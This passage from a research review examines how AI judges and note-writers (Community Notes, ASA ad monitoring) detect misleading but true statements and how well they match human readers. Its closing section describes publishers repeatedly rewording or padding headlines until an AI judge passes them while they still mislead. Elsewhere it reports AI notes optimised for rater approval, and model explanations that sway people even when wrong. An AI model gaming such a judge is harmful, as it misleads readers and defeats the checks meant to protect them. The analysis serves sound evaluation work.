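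The researchers generated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, for example to view a house or give to charity. Twenty annotators rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were, and the researchers compared five automatic measures with the ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| How much the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction | 0.74 |
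| Share of statements that a judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of statements that a judge calls false | 0.61 |
| A judge's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs came closest to people's ratings, and the judge's direct rating was furthest from them. This supports designs that first predict what readers will believe and then compare those beliefs with the evidence. But the ranking is uncertain. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the top correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlations for the next two measures.

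The listener in these conversations was also a model, and another model call estimated its beliefs, so the result doesn't show that belief misalignment tracks what human listeners come to believe. The human ratings don't show this either, because they measure how deceptive the conversations seemed to outsiders. The conversations also contained lies, which may be easier to recognise than misleading truths.

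Belief misalignment has another weakness as a test for misleading statements. It adds up the listener's errors on all the facts, so a helpful statement can cancel out a misleading one. Suppose the house also has a new roof, and the buyer is 50% sure of this at the start, so the starting distance is 1.5 instead of 1.0. If the seller mentions the roof and the buyer fully believes it, the error about the roof falls from 0.5 to 0. This offsets the increases of 0.3 for the size and 0.2 for the garage, so the belief misalignment is zero even though the seller has misled the buyer about both. It would be better to report the change for each fact separately.

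### Scoring a judge when readers disagree

Researchers who measure human readers' beliefs must still decide how to score a judge against them. Suppose they take five true statements, each of which suggests a conclusion the evidence does not support, and measure the share of readers who draw that conclusion. Judge A answers only 1 (misleading) or 0 (not misleading) for each statement, while Judge B estimates the share.

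| Reader inference rate | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |

Judge A agrees with the majority of readers on all five statements. Judge B agrees with the majority on only three, because its answers for the second and third statements are just below one half. But B's answers are closer to the true rates, with an average error of 0.08 compared with 0.29 for A.

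Which judge is more useful depends on the threshold for acting. Judge A makes no mistakes for a newspaper that acts when a majority of readers are misled. A regulator that acts when 30% are misled should flag the first four statements. Judge B would flag exactly those four, while Judge A would miss the fourth and couldn't be adjusted to catch it.

The choice of error measure can also change which judge looks better. If researchers compare each judge with individual readers' answers, recorded as 1 or 0, instead of with the overall rates, A has a lower average absolute error than B, at 0.29 against 0.385. This measure can favor a less accurate forecast. When 60% of readers draw an inference, a forecast of 1 is off by 0.4 on average, while an accurate forecast of 0.6 is off by 0.48. Squaring each error before averaging, as the *Brier score* does, removes this problem. A then scores 0.29 and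 B 0.19, where lower is better, and no judge can improve its expected score by moving its forecast away from the true rate.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that raters usually have to choose one answer, which can hide that they consider more than one reasonable. Suppose 30 out of 100 people think a statement is clearly misleading, 30 think it is clearly harmless, and 40 could accept either label. If three-quarters of those 40 choose "misleading", the total is 60%. A model could have the same split but always choose "harmless" when either label is acceptable, which would give a total of 30%. Researchers would then see a 30-point gap, even though the model and the people differ only in which label they choose when both are acceptable.

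Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They compared this with the usual method, using five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one their method selected. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison for misleading statements, but "misleading" seems at least as open to interpretation as "toxic".

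### Whether a model could replace a human rater

Another approach is to test whether a model agrees with a group of people as well as a member of that group does. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) describes one version, the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. Researchers hold out one annotator at a time and check whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the held-out annotator does.

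Models can do well on such tests when the task is clear. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human experts compared answers to questions with reference answers. The experts agreed closely with one another, with an average kappa of 0.80. Of the 27 models in the top tier, 23 agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, and four agreed with them even more closely.

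Testing whether a model matches people as well as another person would is much less informative for paltering, where people barely agree, because a model can pass while matching them poorly. The judge in *Machine Bullshit* might pass, since it matched the majority on 70% of conversations and a typical person would probably match the majority on about 60%. Passing would make the judge a reasonable substitute for one participant, whose opinion was itself of little use.

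Comparisons with people can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose researchers look only at headlines that split three annotators two to one. Each annotator in the majority agrees with one of the other two, and the third agrees with neither, so on average an annotator agrees with another only a third of the time. Random guesses would match each annotator half the time. They would score higher than the people because the researchers selected headlines on which the people disagreed.

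He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three collections of human ratings from software engineering, such as ratings of how well a summary describes a piece of code. On summaries that divided the raters, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than people did. The researchers then held out one human rater at a time, used only the other raters to identify the disputed summaries, and treated the held-out rater as if that person were the model. The held-out raters showed the same apparent advantage.

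Once He and colleagues compared models and people on equal terms, the best model judges from the original studies did worse overall than people in all three collections. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 are much more capable than those judges but did not do consistently better. Greater capability may therefore not automatically make models better at matching people's opinions on subjective questions. Software engineers rating code summaries differ from newspaper readers, but any comparison on disputed headlines would need the same controls.

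### High agreement with few detections

A judge can agree with people almost all the time and still miss most of the cases that matter. Tang and Qu found an example in November 2026, when they tested whether models could check the labels in a grammar benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which is supposed to sound better. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and for 19 pairs at most half of the people preferred the intended sentence.

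Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna chose between the sentences in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they detected only 9% to 20% of the pairs with bad labels, while a single person detected 47%. For example, half of the people rejected the intended choice between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", and none of the models flagged the pair.

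The high agreement is weak evidence that the models can detect bad labels. About 95% of the labels were good, so a program that accepted every label would also have agreed with people about 95% of the time. When the models instead rated each sentence separately, they detected 38% to 52% of the bad labels but raised many more false alarms.

In English and Quebec French, one of the model checks flagged some pairs whose labels human readers supported. Other language models' accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on these pairs than on the pairs the check accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore have made the benchmark easier for models by removing cases where people and models differ.

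Grammar is a different task, and 19 bad labels are too few for precise estimates. But the risk seems just as serious for datasets of misleading statements, several of which rely on models to write or filter the labels. If models make the same mistakes about how people read, a model that checks the labels could remove the statements that would reveal those mistakes. Researchers should therefore report the share of misleading statements a judge detects, as well as how often it agrees with people.

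### Predicting the results of reader experiments

A judge could avoid some of these problems by predicting the result of a reader experiment instead of giving its own verdict. Researchers would ask it what share of a group of readers will draw a particular inference, then run the experiment to check the prediction.

Numerical ratings from models can be unreliable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 judges rated the quality of 5,000 answers, their scores changed from one attempt to the next and bunched near the top of the scale. Predicted inference rates might have similar problems. Averaging several attempts would reduce the random variation, but not the bunching.

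Asking a model the same yes-or-no question many times wouldn't give the share of readers who draw an inference either. A model that correctly estimates that 60% of readers will infer something could answer "yes" every time it is asked whether most readers will infer it. The share of "yes" answers would measure how consistent the model is, not how much readers disagree.

Training on real survey answers helps models predict how answers vary. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. After training on part of this collection, a 14-billion-parameter model predicted the spread of answers in new studies 26% better than it had before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o.

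Researchers disagree about whether models can also predict the effect an experiment measures. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, a paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. Judging by its title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues for caution.

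The effect of a misleading statement is the difference in false beliefs between people who read it and people who didn't. In the invented survey about cheese slices, 40% of shoppers who saw the milk claim held a false belief about calcium, compared with 12% of the control group. If a model predicted 40% for both groups, it would be right about the shoppers who saw the claim, but its predictions would wrongly imply that the claim had no effect. Predictions of 33% and 5% would be wrong for both groups but would give the correct effect of 28 points. A judge needs to get this difference right, so researchers should ask it to predict the rate of false belief in both groups.

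There is little evidence on how well models predict people's reactions to deceptive texts. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compares a model judge's decisions about whether texts seem trustworthy with people's ratings. The judge's trust scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human ratings. Between a text the judge had accepted and one it had rejected, people's ratings would favour the accepted text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

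Nobody appears to have published a test of how well current models predict the share of readers who draw a false inference from a misleading statement. The experiment on 43 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent" would provide an easy first test, since its inference rates varied so widely. Researchers could ask a model to predict all 43 rates and check whether its errors were smaller than those from guessing the average rate every time. However, models may have learned these results in training, so a stricter test would use new sentences and record the model's predictions before anyone surveyed readers.

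### Which readers should count

Every comparison between a model's verdicts and those of human readers depends on which people the researchers ask. In the framework of Guerdan and colleagues, the researcher must specify a population of raters, such as all the users in a region, a demographic group like women over 45, or a set of experts like licensed radiologists. They also treat the threshold for acting on the ratings as a policy decision, because the ratings do not determine it.

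The participants in existing studies may not resemble the readers a judge is supposed to protect. Liang and colleagues recruited Americans from an online panel who had approval rates of at least 95% on previous work. These participants had just read a definition of paltering and were looking for it. Someone asking a chatbot about an investment fund usually hasn't read a definition and isn't looking for paltering, so they may be easier to mislead.

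Journalists know more about headlines, but they may be less strict than readers. When Rony interviewed 12 journalists and 12 readers, the journalists stressed the audience's responsibility to read critically, while the readers expected headlines to be trustworthy. A model trained only on journalists' verdicts might therefore accept headlines that readers consider unfair. Ordinary readers are better suited to showing what a statement leads people to believe, though experts are better at deciding what the evidence supports.

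An average across all readers can also hide a high rate among the people most at risk. Suppose 10,000 people read a headline about a vaccine. Among 9,000 of them, 10% draw an unsupported inference about its safety. The other 1,000 are parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child that week, and 80% of them draw it. The overall rate is 17%, so an editor with a threshold of 20% would leave the headline unchanged, although it misled most of the parents. Separate rates for each group would let the editor give more weight to the one with the most at stake.

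A model may still get these separate rates wrong when it is told which readers to imagine. Tang and Qu instructed their models to answer as native speakers of Quebec French. Given two sentences that differed only in using *copinages* or *plugs*, 11 of the 12 native speakers chose the one with *copinages*, but six of the seven model checks flagged that choice as wrong. Researchers would therefore have to test a judge separately on each group whose reactions it is meant to predict.

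## What systems in use show about such judgements

In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers judge whether posts mislead readers. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a source, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and X shows the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

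### True posts with notes

Contributors must say why they consider a post misleading. X lists missing context and factual errors as separate reasons, so a contributor can object to a post without calling it false.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) provide some evidence on how often this happens. They collected posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Of 29,294 such posts, 968 had a displayed note, and Grok had judged 152 of those true. The notes on these 152 posts contained the following objections.

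| Objection | Share of 171 notes |
|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 57.3% |
| The facts stand, but the framing or implication is wrong | 20.5% |
| Context is missing | 6.4% |
| The claim was accurate but is now out of date | 5.8% |
| A minor detail is wrong | 4.7% |
| Other or unclassified | 5.3% |

People with different viewpoints therefore sometimes agree that an accurate post misleads. However, a language model sorted the notes, and nobody checked the results. Grok may also have been wrong about some of the posts. Its "true" verdicts include answers with minor caveats, which may have mentioned some of the missing context.

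A missing note doesn't show that a post is harmless. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one displayed. Notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Accurate notes were also less likely to appear on polarising topics. Yi's example of poverty figures under Trump and Biden could easily go without a note because raters would disagree along party lines.

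X never displays notes that call a post "not misleading". Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and 61% of the ratings on those notes were "helpful", compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading. Anyone who used only displayed notes as labels would have no posts confirmed as not misleading, but could find some through the public ratings of the hidden notes.

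People also disagree about what a post implies. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators decided whether an existing note applied to a new post. They agreed on 74% of 186 pairs, with a kappa of only 0.30. They disagreed most often about whether the post made or implied a factual claim or only expressed an opinion or reaction. Half of the disagreements involved two notes, so the low kappa may be due more to those notes than to the task.

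### Notes written by models

X began accepting Community Notes written by AI systems in September 2025, though human raters still decide which notes appear. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June. They built the system and work for the company that runs Community Notes.

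*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. These rates are not directly comparable, because people can write about any post, while AI writers received only posts that users had already flagged. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, removed much of this difference in posts by comparing 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

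Complaints about AI notes are more relevant to judging misleadingness than display rates are. Raters marked the AI note as not needed in 36.6% of ratings that were not fully favourable, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker explain that their system often took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. Purnell also found that raters' most common criticism of AI notes was that they were unnecessary. These systems could find something inaccurate in a post without recognising that few readers would believe it.

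Raters say whether a note is helpful, not what they believed before reading it, so high ratings do not show that a note corrected a false belief. Miller and colleagues designed the Community Writer to earn high ratings. It drafts up to three notes with each of two models, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best draft from each model. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. The system also deletes published notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. If raters tend to overlook a kind of misleading statement, a system trained on their ratings will probably learn to overlook it too.

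### Dependence on evidence

AI note writers search the web before writing, which helps only if they find the right evidence. DeVerna and colleagues tested models with and without web search on PolitiFact claims in late 2025. Web search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

Much of the benefit of search for the GPT models probably came from finding PolitiFact's answer, since 44% to 46% of their responses linked to its article about the claim on their own. Curated summaries of PolitiFact's articles added a further 0.16 to the score of GPT-4o with search. Across all the models, the summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average.

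DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to information rather than by how they reason about it. Their results don't fully support the claim about reasoning, because the models could copy PolitiFact's verdicts from the summaries. The results show that a model can apply a finished fact-check, which is useful when an old misleading claim returns. Current models may search better than these did, but they can't find a fact-check of a new headline that nobody has checked yet.

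A newspaper that checks its own headlines already has the article and the reporter's notes, and a regulator can demand evidence from an advertiser. A social media platform usually has only the post and whatever others have published.

### Finding misleading advertisements

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates advertising in the UK, uses an AI system called Active Ad Monitoring to collect online ads and pick out those that may break particular rules, such as those on environmental claims. Staff then decide whether an ad needs action, and the ASA's council makes the formal rulings. In December 2023, for example, the ASA ruled against an ad the system had found, in which Lufthansa invited people to "fly more sustainably". The system only had to recognise an environmental claim that might be a problem, while people decided what consumers would understand by it and whether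 the airline's evidence supported that meaning.

This division of work makes sense because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when misleading statements are rare. Qwen3-VL-235B caught 76% of the misleading news previews in MM-Misleading and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected results if it checked 10,000 previews with the same error rates.

| Share of previews that mislead | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
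|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the benchmark | 3,800 | 200 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,520 | 320 | 83% |
| 2% | 152 | 392 | 28% |

The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many ordinary previews mislead readers. At that rate, a platform that automatically labelled every flagged preview "misleading" would be wrong almost three times out of four. The same flags would be useful to a team of reviewers, who would find about one misleading preview in every four they read, compared with one in 50 if they read at random. The reviewers would still miss the 48 misleading previews that the model passed.

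X uses signs from users that a post needs a note to select posts for AI writers. According to Miller and colleagues, the smallest of the four feeds for AI writers contains about 430 posts a day, for which several users have explicitly requested a note. The largest contains about 24,400, including some that only one user has questioned. The smallest feed includes 24% of posts with a displayed human-written note, and the largest includes 73%. A post in the smallest feed is therefore about 19 times as likely to have such a note as a post in the largest. Concentrating on posts that users have questioned makes flags more reliable, but it misses statements that mislead readers without making anyone suspicious.

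### What warnings do to readers

A false alarm does more harm if readers believe it. *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which DeVerna's team showed each of 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants either saw no fact-checks, saw ChatGPT's, could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, or saw fact-checks by people. One group rated whether the headlines were accurate, and another said whether they would share them.

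ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false, but it called only 15% of the true ones true and was unsure about most of the rest. Participants were 12.75% less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and 9.12% more likely to believe false headlines when it was unsure. Overall, its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks made people 18.06% more likely to believe true headlines, which suggests that X's readers miss a benefit when it hides notes that defend accurate posts.

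The version of ChatGPT tested is now outdated, and a better model would make fewer of these mistakes. Readers' responses to a wrong verdict may change less. In the 2% example, there are about 2.6 false alarms for every correct flag. For public flags to do as much good as harm, each correct one would have to help readers about 2.6 times as much as each false alarm hurt them. However, the labels in the experiment were about truth, so calling a true headline "misleading" could have a smaller or larger effect.

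Warnings can also change how readers judge statements that don't carry one. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made people think unlabelled ones were more accurate. Readers might trust the 48 missed previews more because other previews carried warnings.

Adding the missing fact would probably be safer than attaching a label. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which users trusted notes with context more than simple misinformation flags. Under the claim about census gadgets, a note that the government will supply the gadgets would show readers what the claim left out. If the note is unnecessary, reading it takes only a few seconds.

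Wang, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *The explanation makes sense*, asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, before and after seeing GPT-4's classification and explanation. Seeing these made people more confident, whether the model was right or wrong. Detailed explanations changed more decisions than brief ones, and they misled some participants. The result resembles what happened when people read o3-mini's reasoning about paltering, although political bias is a different and perhaps more subjective question than whether a headline creates an unsupported belief. It matters for any system that relies on human reviewers. A regulator could ask its staff to record their own view of an ad before they see the model's explanation, then check how often they change their minds and whether the changes are improvements.

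### Who gets to flag true statements

Whoever runs a judge chooses which readers count and how many of them must be misled for a statement to count as misleading. This could give the operator a lot of power over accurate speech. The choice of evidence adds to this power. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with web search mostly cited highly rated sources, but these sources tended to lean left. They could not tell whether the models were biased or whether accuracy and political leaning were linked in the sources themselves.

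Community Notes limits this power by letting a broad group of people approve or reject each note. X also publishes the ratings and the scoring code, which let Wack and Warren confirm the rule that hides "not misleading" notes. But that rule shows how much power the platform keeps, because no number of favourable ratings can override it. The power to propose notes is also becoming concentrated. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI. They interpret this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI notes. It could also mean that people had stopped looking for problems, which would matter because raters can only approve objections that someone has proposed.

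Some groups of raters like the AI notes more than others do. Li and Bakker estimate that, on a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Among right-leaning raters, the difference was about 0.01.

Defenders of such a judge can reply that editors, regulators and courts already decide which true statements mislead. A model could make those decisions easier to challenge if its owner published, for each flagged statement, the inference it predicted readers would draw, the predicted share of readers who would draw it and the threshold for flagging. Critics could then survey readers to check the prediction. This reply is convincing only if the owner publishes all three, because critics can't test a "misleading" label on its own.

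What happens after a judge flags a statement also matters. A newspaper can use a judge on its own headlines without taking power from anyone, but a platform takes a great deal when it automatically hides posts using a secret threshold. Adding a note falls in between, though even an unapproved note can do damage. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly said MSNBC's video of a Boston protest was from 2017. X never approved the note for display, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted.

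### Writers who adapt

Anyone who can query a judge can keep rewording a misleading statement until it passes. The Community Writer does something similar for a legitimate purpose when it drafts several notes and submits those that a classifier scores highest. A publisher could generate 50 versions of a headline and choose one that passes but still misleads readers. If the judge used claim expansion, padding the headline with obvious facts might be enough to get it past.

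Some changes writers make to pass the check would be welcome, such as a campaigner adding that the government will supply the census gadgets. Other rewording could change the verdict without changing what readers believe, and the judge's own scores can't distinguish the two kinds of change. To tell them apart, the judge's owner would have to survey readers about a sample of statements that passed, especially those that writers had revised after a failed check.

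Keeping the judge secret would make it harder to game, but its owner's decisions would be harder to challenge. As a compromise, the owner could publish the standard and the reasons for past flags, but limit how many unpublished drafts a writer can test. X similarly limits AI writers that submit too many poor notes. Those with a success score of 10%, calculated from how many of their notes raters accept and reject, may submit 50 notes a day, while those with 20% may submit 500. Such limits work less well against someone who can run a similar model privately, find a wording that passes, and submit it only once.
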